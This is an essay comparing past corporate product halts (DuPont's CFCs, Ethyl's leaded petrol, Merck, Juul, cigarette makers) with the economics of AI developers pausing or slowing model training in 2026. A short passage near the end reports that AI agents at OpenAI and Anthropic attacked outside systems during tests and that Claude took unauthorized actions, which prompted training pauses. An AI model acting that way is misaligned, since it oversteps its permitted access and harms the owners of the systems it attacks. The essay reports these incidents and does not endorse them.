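| Google, Maven, 2018 | Under 0.01% | Large for the cloud division | Other government cloud work | Low | Low | Renewal of one contract | Weapons pledge dropped in 2025 |
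| IBM, facial recognition, 2020 | Unpublished, probably tiny | Unclear | Other data analytics | Some | Low | "General purpose" software | None formally, but a police matching contract in 2023 |
| Amazon, facial recognition, 2020 | Unpublished, probably tiny | Unclear | Same software, other customers | Some | Low | Police | None |
| Microsoft, facial recognition, 2020 | None | Some | Same software, other customers | Some | Low | US police departments | None |
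| Meta, face tagging, 2021 | None directly | Small then, larger with smart glasses | None needed | State laws in force | High | One feature and its faceprints | New face recognition uses from 2024 |
| Merck, Vioxx, 2004 | 11% | Damaged by the trial | Arcoxia, not approved in the US | Moderate | Very high | Worldwide | None |
| Juul, mint pods, 2019 | Reportedly 70% of pod sales | Shrinking | Menthol and tobacco pods | Very high | High | One flavor, US | None |
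| CVS, tobacco, 2014 | 1.6% | Shrinking | Health-care services | Low | Low | All its stores | None |
| 3M, PFOS, 2000 | About 2% | Unclear | Other PFAS | Low at first, higher later | Low at first, vast later | PFOS and related chemicals | None |
| 3M, all PFAS, 2022 | Just under 4% | Shrinking | None that replaced the business | High | Very high | Manufacture, not all use | None |

Ten of the twelve product lines brought in less than 5 percent of their company's revenue, assuming the unpublished figures are as small as they appear. Merck and Juul gave up a larger share, both under heavy legal pressure.

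Revenue share is a poor way to rank the sacrifices, though. Monsanto gave up no sales, but its option on sterile seed was worth $580 million on the higher of the rough estimates, nearly twice the $300 million that DuPont's whole CFC business may have been worth.

Google and Meta are the clearest examples of companies returning to a kind of work they had given up. Both had kept the engineers and the underlying technology, and their markets had become more attractive. No company resumed making CFCs or mint pods for the American market, but the law closed that market soon after the halts. Keeping a promise is therefore weak evidence of sincerity unless the company was free to break it and had some reason to. CVS and Amazon have kept their promises without being forced to, although neither had much to gain from resuming.

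### Are Merck and Juul counterexamples?

Merck and Juul are the only companies in the table that could disprove the strict claim that companies voluntarily halt a product only when little revenue is at stake. Whether they do depends on what counts as a large product line and a voluntary halt.

The threshold for a large product line must be set independently of the cases. One option is 10 percent, because American accounting rules generally require a public company to report separately on any segment that supplies at least that share of its revenue, profit or assets. Vioxx was just large enough to count as central by that standard, but a defender of the claim who had chosen 15 percent beforehand could have called it peripheral.

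Juul's mint pods would pass any reasonable revenue threshold if a flavor counts as a product line. But it is at least as natural to treat pods as the line and mint as one variety. In that case Juul never halted its main business, since it kept selling pods and many mint buyers could switch to menthol. Almost any product can look central or peripheral depending on where one draws its boundaries. CFCs, for example, were 2 percent of DuPont's revenue but the core of the division that made them.

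Both companies stopped voluntarily by the test used so far, because the law still allowed them to sell the product on the day they stopped. The strict claim is therefore false if the threshold is 10 percent. A defender of the claim can reply that a halt is voluntary only if the company would have made it without the threat of a ban or lawsuits. Juul would almost certainly fail that test, and Merck probably would too.

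A defender of the claim must then exclude every case that involved serious legal pressure. That removes DuPont, Meta and 3M's second exit, and leaves Monsanto, Google, CVS, 3M in 2000 and, less certainly, the three facial recognition vendors. None of these gave up a line of business that brought in a large share of its revenue, so the table supports a narrower claim, that no company in it gave up such a line without serious legal pressure.

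### Ethyl and leaded petrol

Some of the evidence that companies avoid large losses has to come from companies that refused to stop. One was Ethyl Corporation, which sold tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that prevents "knocking", or uneven burning in an engine. In 1962 Albemarle, a much smaller paper manufacturer, bought Ethyl for $200 million and took its name, according to the company history *Ethyl Corporation*. The combined business drew 60 percent of its sales from the additive.

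A few years later the geochemist Clair Patterson concluded that airborne lead was poisoning people. Ethyl maintained that Patterson and the scientists who agreed with him were wrong. In its report for 1972, Ethyl (1973) told shareholders that it had testified to the "invalidity" of the government's claim that lead in petrol endangered health. Ethyl could cite some real uncertainty, since the head of the EPA had acknowledged that government medical experts disagreed about the evidence.

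Lead compounds supplied 34 percent of Ethyl's $632 million in sales that year and, by its own account, a substantially higher share of its profit. Ethyl did not publish the figure, but its chemicals business earned about 29 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales. At that margin, lead compounds would have earned about $62 million, or half of the company's operating profit. Ethyl also warned that its other chemicals shared plants and raw materials with the lead compounds, so losing the lead business would make them less profitable too.

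The EPA issued rules in 1973 to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, and Ethyl sued. In January 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rules down. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, the panel held that the agency had applied the wrong legal standard and that its evidence would have been too weak even under the right one. The full court voted 6 to 3 to rehear the case.

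The dispute was about how much proof a regulator needs. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency had found a significant risk of harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full court ruled that this finding was enough. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) reports that the vote was close and the judges deeply divided. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that June. In September the EPA postponed its tightest limit to October 1979 because it feared petrol shortages.

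The lawsuit made financial sense for Ethyl. The company had $62 million in annual profit at stake, so a delay that preserved even a tenth of that for one year was worth about $6 million, probably more than the legal fees.

A halt would have cost Ethyl far more. In 1972 the EPA estimated that its rules would reduce American use of lead additives by about 60 percent by 1978. Even if that reduction had been certain and had applied to Ethyl's sales everywhere, the company would have kept about $25 million a year in operating profit, a fifth of its total. It could expect to keep more, because the rules did not apply abroad. Its foreign operating profit from chemicals rose from $20.6 million in 1972 to $39.4 million in 1974. Sales of the additive grew that year in every foreign market except Japan, and Ethyl opened new distribution facilities in Brazil and Turkey and planned terminals in Taiwan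 and Indonesia. No treaty restricted lead in petrol, whereas CFC producers had to accept one that covered most of their markets.

In April 1974 Ethyl began selling a substitute for lead, MMT, a manganese compound that prevents knocking in unleaded petrol. But refiners were selling both leaded and unleaded petrol, so Ethyl could sell an additive for each and had no need to give up lead.

Meanwhile the company used its profits to buy businesses in plastics, aluminium, coal and life insurance. By 1985 lead additives supplied only 10 percent of its profit. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*.

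Ethyl closed its plant in Sarnia, Ontario, but kept selling the lead additive elsewhere by buying it from Octel, a British producer. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Orders* (1998), the US Federal Trade Commission objected that the closure and the supply agreement would limit competition and raise prices. Later that year the two companies signed a new *Antiknock Marketing and Sales Agreement* (1998). In its opening clauses, they acknowledged that governments around the world had effectively banned or severely limited lead additives.

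Tetraethyl lead brought in $25.1 million of Ethyl's $820.9 million in sales in 2000, according to results published by The Auto Channel (2001). Its share of sales had fallen from 60 percent to 3 percent in four decades, and Ethyl was still selling it. Dependence on the additive explains why the company fought so hard in the 1970s, but not why it kept selling lead after it had become a small part of sales.

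Profit may explain why Ethyl kept selling lead additives. When Ethyl was reorganizing into a holding company, the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases reported that lead still earned significant profits on little revenue. In the last quarter of 2000, Ethyl's much larger business in other petroleum additives made a small operating loss before one-off items. Lead was therefore a small part of Ethyl's sales but perhaps not of its profits, and a company has little reason to leave a declining market early if staying requires no further investment.

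Ethyl's history also complicates any comparison based on how large a product line was when a company halted it. If Ethyl had stopped selling lead in 2000, giving up 3 percent of its sales would have been easy, but only because it had spent decades buying other businesses while it kept selling lead.

### The cigarette companies' Frank Statement

American cigarette manufacturers depended on one product even more than Ethyl did. In late 1953 the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours. Earlier studies had already found more lung cancer among smokers. On 4 January 1954 most of the large companies replied with *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", denied that anyone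 had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research through a new industry committee.

That March, George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, went further and said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful. Like DuPont's 1975 promise on CFCs, his statement left the company to judge the evidence itself. DuPont, which earned about 98 percent of its revenue from other products, eventually accepted the evidence against CFCs. The cigarette companies did not stop when the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

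The cigarette companies depended more on their product than DuPont and Merck did, but they also lacked nearly everything else that made halting cheaper for those two companies. Congress responded to the 1964 report by requiring warning labels, so a ban was unlikely. Smokers who sued won almost nothing for four decades. The companies had no product outside tobacco that their customers would have bought instead, and a company that stopped alone would have lost its smokers to rivals. The case therefore fits the claim that companies halt only small product lines and the claim that halting depends on its cost equally well.

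### Small lines that companies keep

According to the peripherality claim, a product line's small size is necessary for a halt but not sufficient. People often confuse the two when they dismiss a halt by saying that the company could easily spare the money.

Companies keep many objectionable products that they could easily give up. Google signed its classified military contract in 2026 although defence work was a tiny share of its revenue. Walgreens and Walmart kept selling cigarettes after CVS stopped. 3M went on producing other PFAS chemicals for 22 years after it gave up PFOS.

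DuPont is good evidence that managers still need a reason to halt a product line even when it is small and therefore cheap to halt. CFCs were a minor part of its business throughout the 13 years between its conditional promise and its decision to phase them out, so the size of the CFC business can't explain why DuPont refused for most of that period and then agreed. Something else had changed, as it had with Google's drone contract.

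### Why most halts would involve small lines anyway

A large company sells many products, so most of them bring in a small share of its revenue. If a company had 50 equal product lines, one picked at random would supply 2 percent of its revenue, about the same share as CFCs at DuPont or PFOS at 3M.

Suppose critics object to 900 small product lines and 100 large ones, and companies halt 5 percent of each. Then 45 of the 50 halted lines, or 90 percent, are small, even though companies halt small and large lines at the same rate.

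Suppose instead that companies protect their large lines and halt only 1 percent of them. The halts would then total 45 small lines and 1 large one, raising the small share from 90 percent to about 98 percent. An observer who saw only a dozen halts couldn't tell those shares apart, and so couldn't detect the protection. Even with equal halting rates, a random sample of twelve halts would contain no large line about 28 percent of the time. The twelve halts in the table aren't a random sample, since Merck and Juul were included because they gave up so much revenue.

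Journalists pay more attention when a company gives up a large business, so large halts should be overrepresented among the well-known cases. The lack of an obvious example of a large halt without legal pressure is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that such halts are rare. But journalists also pay more attention to famous companies, which tend to be big and diversified, so the well-known cases should also lean toward products that bring in a small share of a company's revenue.

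The missing example is stronger evidence if many large product lines were criticized without serious legal pressure, but nobody has counted them. If companies halted 5 percent of such lines, the chance of seeing no halt would be less than 1 percent among 100 lines but about 36 percent among 20.

Decisions never to launch a product are even harder to find. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for systems that organizations had abandoned or decided not to build. They found 91 cases of abandonment. In 85 percent of them, the organization dropped the system after it was in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91.

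The researchers also surveyed 28 people who worked on AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Ethical concerns played a part in only 3 of the 17, while development difficulties, such as unreliable data or poor performance, played a part in 14. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks. Still, the contrast suggests that the answer depends heavily on the source of the cases, because a database of controversies contains mostly products that upset someone, and many projects end quietly because they don't work.

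Public explanations can also mislead. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, of producing misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that the university's public statement on its withdrawal mentioned only the cost of maintenance. A researcher who relied on such statements would count some acts of restraint as ordinary closures. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake, because a company that drops an unpromising product can claim it did so on principle.

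### Studies of restraint beyond companies

Two research projects have looked for restraint more broadly, including by governments and scientists. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes one of them, a survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt although they seemed valuable. Maas has counted about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more investigation.

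Most examples of deliberate abandonment are government programmes. Governments pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to protect its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. These cases are evidence that states sometimes give up things of great strategic value, but we can't use them to test whether restraint happens only when little revenue is at stake, because governments don't depend on sales of the technologies they give up.

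A few of the examples are commercial. For centuries, investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the cost formula, this belief corresponds to a high p, the chance of losing the profits to law, which made the investment look worthless. A weaker example is the decline of electric cars after 1900, which the essay attributes to drivers' taste for touring and to an image of petrol cars as more masculine. Batteries were also poor, so manufacturers may have followed the better technology.

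Maas thinks the survey probably understates how often restraint happens. Abandoned plans get less attention than weapons that were built, and some leave no record. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. These are good reasons to expect missing cases, but to find out how common restraint is, one would also need to count the technologies that people could have given up and didn't.

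The research organization AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then study the promising ones. They have investigated three so far. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs among the plausible cases not yet examined, though DuPont might not qualify because it expected to profit from the replacements.

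In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) reports on the three that the project did investigate:

- Geoengineering, which could reduce global warming by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Many countries have restricted nuclear power, some at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
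- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

The sums are far larger than anything in the table of company halts. But Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubt is that it isn't clear who could have captured the money. Pfizer and Moderna, for instance, might have earned little extra by selling their vaccines two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. Society may have given up trillions of dollars without any company losing a large part of its own revenue. Laws and ethics boards also enforced much of the restraint, so that part was not voluntary in the sense used for companies.

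The nuclear case raises another problem for the claim that restraint happens only when little revenue is at stake. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper as the industry built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, and costs rose. Restraint had helped keep the business small. The same could happen inside a company if managers hold back a controversial product for years and then cancel it. Low sales would make the cancellation look easy, even though the company had already given up most of what the product might have earned.

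## What the precedents imply for AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI resemble Ethyl in the 1970s more than DuPont in 1988. Each earns nearly all its revenue from AI models, so stopping development of stronger ones would threaten its whole business. Both have held back models and paused some training without obvious harm to their sales. But if either company stopped permanently on its own, it would probably lose most of its value, because investors have paid for growth that would no longer come.

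### Which companies depend on AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes this figure from the company's S-1, the prospectus required before a public share offering in the US. Customers who pay by usage can cut their spending without cancelling anything, and they supplied 83 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

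Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) estimates that advertising supplied about 6 percent of that revenue. OpenAI shows these ads in ChatGPT, so even this income depends on its models.

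Both companies have also promised to buy vast amounts of computing capacity to train and run models. Tully counts $630 billion of these contracts at Anthropic and says the company cannot cancel 70 percent of them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the total nearer $800 billion. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these bills are fixed while customers can leave at any time. A developer that stopped training would still owe much of the money.

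Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have other businesses that bring in money. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could survive a halt that would ruin Anthropic. But a halt would also cost these companies the growth they expect from AI, and their capital spending suggests they expect a great deal. According to their published results, Alphabet spent about $91 billion on data centres, servers and other long-lived assets in 2025, or 23 percent of its revenue, and Meta spent $72 billion, or 36 percent. Microsoft spent $88 billion in the year to June 2025, or 31 percent. They would have spent some of this without AI, but not most of the recent increase.

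Falling behind in AI could also hurt a company's older businesses. Google, for example, could lose search revenue, because someone who asks a rival's chatbot a question doesn't see the advertisements beside Google's search results.

The large companies also earn money from the specialists. Huxiu lists Anthropic's compute agreements with Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Spread evenly over ten years, Google's agreement would be worth about 3 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue each year. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic or OpenAI decided to stop growing, its suppliers would lose business and have reason to oppose the decision.

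So AI is not peripheral at any of the five companies, but a halt would cost Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta a smaller fraction (F in the earlier formula) of its total value than it would cost the other two.

### Four kinds of AI halt

People often use "pause" for decisions with very different costs.

| What the company halts | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of current models | Nearly all revenue, if it sells little else | The technology, and the option to resume |
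| Release of a finished model | The extra sales the model would have brought | Sales of older models, and use of the new one inside the company |
| One use or class of customer | That business, and perhaps the goodwill of a government | All other sales |
| Training of stronger models | Future products and, in time, customers who move to rivals | Current sales, and the money it would have spent on training |

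Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has voluntarily stopped selling its main models. The closest event came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which Fudan University identifies as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that such an order differs from what safety advocates mean by a pause. Such a pause would prevent the next model from being built, take effect before release, and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance.

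OpenAI voluntarily shelved its video generator Sora, but probably not out of restraint. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) describes Sora as one of several expensive side projects that the company put aside to focus on its chatbot and business tools.

### What it would cost to stop training

A developer that stopped training might have more cash in the short run. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving its customers, which left $2.2 billion. It spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including training, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese report by 龙 on figures that OpenAI gave its shareholders. Suppose half of that $8.6 billion went into building stronger models. If OpenAI had stopped that work at the start of the quarter and immediately lost every customer, it would have saved $4.3 billion and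 given up the $2.2 billion left after serving costs. Its compute contracts would have reduced the saving, but a short-term need for cash does not explain why OpenAI keeps training.

The real loss is future growth, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of its size. The calculation assumes the following:

- Yearly revenue starts at $67 billion, four times the $16.8 billion that Parekh gives for the third quarter.
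- Anthropic's operating margin was 8 percent in the second quarter, when compute took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. Without training it saves half of the compute bill and enough on staff and other costs to raise the margin to 50 percent.
- Profits arrive at the end of each year, the discount rate is 10 percent, and there is no tax.
- Cash and unneeded compute contracts cancel out. The contracts that Anthropic can't cancel come to about $441 billion, worth $271 billion today if it pays them evenly over ten years. It held about $132 billion in June and raised some $118 billion in November.
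- Without a halt, the company is worth the $1.5 trillion of its share sale.

| What happens after training stops | Value of the remaining business | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on, and revenue halves every year | $56 billion | 96% |
| Revenue stays where it is for good | $336 billion | 78% |
| All developers stop, and revenue grows 30% a year until year five, then levels off | $815 billion | 46% |

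All of these inputs are debatable, and the 50 percent margin is generous. Forlini reports that the shares were trading 45 percent above their offer price by 4 December, which would make every loss in the table larger. But the result does not depend much on how quickly customers leave. Even if none left, Anthropic would lose more than three-quarters of its value, because a business with flat revenue is worth far less than one whose revenue investors expect to multiply.

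A halt that bound everyone would cost Anthropic about half as much as halting alone. Customers would have no better model to move to, and many firms that have barely started using AI could still adopt existing models.

OpenAI's results this autumn offer some evidence of how fast customers would leave a developer that stopped improving. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, then stayed flat for two months. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but growth had already stalled before OpenAI released that model on 17 November. On OpenRouter, where software developers can switch between companies' models, GPT-6.2 drew 5.9 percent of spending, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. Anthropic had a similar but smaller slowdown in the third quarter,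 which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to a period when its models had fallen behind in practical quality.

OpenAI's growth stopped soon after a strong quarter, and a disappointing new model did not restart it, but its revenue did not fall. OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than a bank that has built Claude or ChatGPT into its systems, so a developer that stopped improving its models might lose less than half its revenue each year. But announcing that it would never improve them would give customers a stronger reason to leave than one weak release would.

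### Models held back and customers refused

Narrower halts have been much cheaper. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. If a general release would have added 20 percent to second-quarter sales at a 50 percent margin, Anthropic gave up about $1.2 billion in profit, less than 0.1 percent of its November valuation.

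Limited release has since become common. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now release some models to selected partners first and have slowed other releases. These delays protect the public from misuse for a while and give defenders time to repair their software, but a developer can still use a withheld model to build the next one.

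Anthropic's refusal of a customer was riskier. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

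The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. The designation threatened much more revenue, since other customers might avoid a supplier the government had labelled a danger. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections. The refusal also won it admirers, and its app went to the top of Apple's download chart within days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the following quarter, so the damage was at least bearable, though nobody can say what sales would have been without the dispute.

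The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

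Anthropic's refusal to sign counts against a cynical view of AI companies, because the company accepted a serious risk that signing would have avoided. The refusal also supports the weak form of the peripherality claim, since military work was a small part of Anthropic's business. Google, however, signed even though it depended less on AI.

Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions or fictional characters, also refused a class of customer. In November 2025, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with the chatbots.

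On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. In early December it said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Character.AI also faced the lawsuits and much larger competitors, so this sequence doesn't show that the limits on minors caused the failure. But it had no second business to make up for lost users, so the limits would have hurt it more than a similar rule would hurt Google.

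Google and Meta have mostly moved away from voluntary restraint. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Meta has been planning to add face recognition to its glasses.

### From a promise to pause to a slower pace

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development of its main product, its AI models, if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that commitment with safety roadmaps that the company grades itself on.

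Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a narrower commitment, in an appendix about competitors. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes it as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while the company lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic has used up its lead over rivals. A company two months ahead would therefore delay for at most about two months, and in theory would not fall behind anyone. The promise covers only the period when a halt would cause little displacement.

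Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the original promise, and concludes that the company kept only the promises it could afford. The timing fits, but a higher valuation doesn't by itself make a pause harder to afford. If the cost of pausing grows at the same rate as the company's value, it remains the same share of that value. Stronger competitors and fixed compute bills better explain the change.

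In the summer, OpenAI and then Anthropic temporarily stopped some training after their AI agents had attacked outside systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Axios adds that Anthropic moved teams to other work until they met certain security criteria. Both companies voluntarily halted part of their main line, though only briefly. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45 percent that quarter.

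Executives also began to argue for a slower pace across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, though not stop training them. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on speed would need agreement among companies and, eventually, governments. Leaders of other large AI companies supported his call, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

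In November Amodei went a little further, saying Anthropic would delay one pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to help develop others.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delayed run would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures come from a forecasting model and are highly uncertain. Still, a developer can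 accept a short delay because it hardly changes the developer's position in the race, and for the same reason the delay does little to slow the technology.

### Could a developer stop alone?

The precedents can be read as evidence that AI companies will not voluntarily halt their main product line. No company in the earlier comparison gave up a large share of its revenue without serious legal pressure, and DuPont had replacements to sell. A developer that stopped training would have only its older models to sell, and rivals are ready to take its customers. Google's latest model was already gaining market share while OpenAI's revenue was flat.

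The companies largely agree. In June, Anthropic warned that one developer slowing down could backfire if less cautious ones carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve AI. Axios reports that neither of the two leading developers is stopping.

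Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Like DuPont in 1975, Anthropic would judge the evidence itself. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic does this only some of the time.

On the more hopeful reading, a halt need not cover a whole product line, and law, liability and staff can make a partial halt affordable. The events of 2026 partly support this.

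Expected regulation helps most when a company adopts a rule shortly before the law requires it, as Juul did with mint pods. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to improve others. If managers were sure that Congress would impose one within a year, adopting it now would put their companies at a disadvantage for only that year. Such a law has become more realistic since the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, which made investors worry about a crackdown, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). But if Anthropic stopped completely before its competitors, it would face an expected loss of nearly half its value, even with a 50 percent chance that the law would soon make everybody stop.

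Liability could also become important, since Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, so once damages would exceed that amount, a worse disaster adds nothing to their losses. Liability should therefore discourage moderate harms, such as a model breaking into a customer's network, better than it discourages the extreme harms that safety advocates fear most.

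Staff have some influence because good researchers are scarce. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that competitors took more interest in the practice when those recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. Similar pressure could lead companies across the industry to adopt outside evaluations or a short waiting period. Staff would find it much harder to win a permanent halt, partly because many own shares that would lose most of their value.

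The evidence supports the pessimistic reading when a company would have to halt its main product, and the hopeful one when the restraint is narrower. Neither reading settles whether one company's halt could change what the others do. The physicist Max Tegmark, a longtime advocate of AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now cite as their excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

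Lifland wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei would rather keep building at a slower pace while governments talk, because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. DuPont's history partly supports both positions. Its 1988 announcement influenced governments, but by then its main competitors' governments had already signed the Montreal Protocol.
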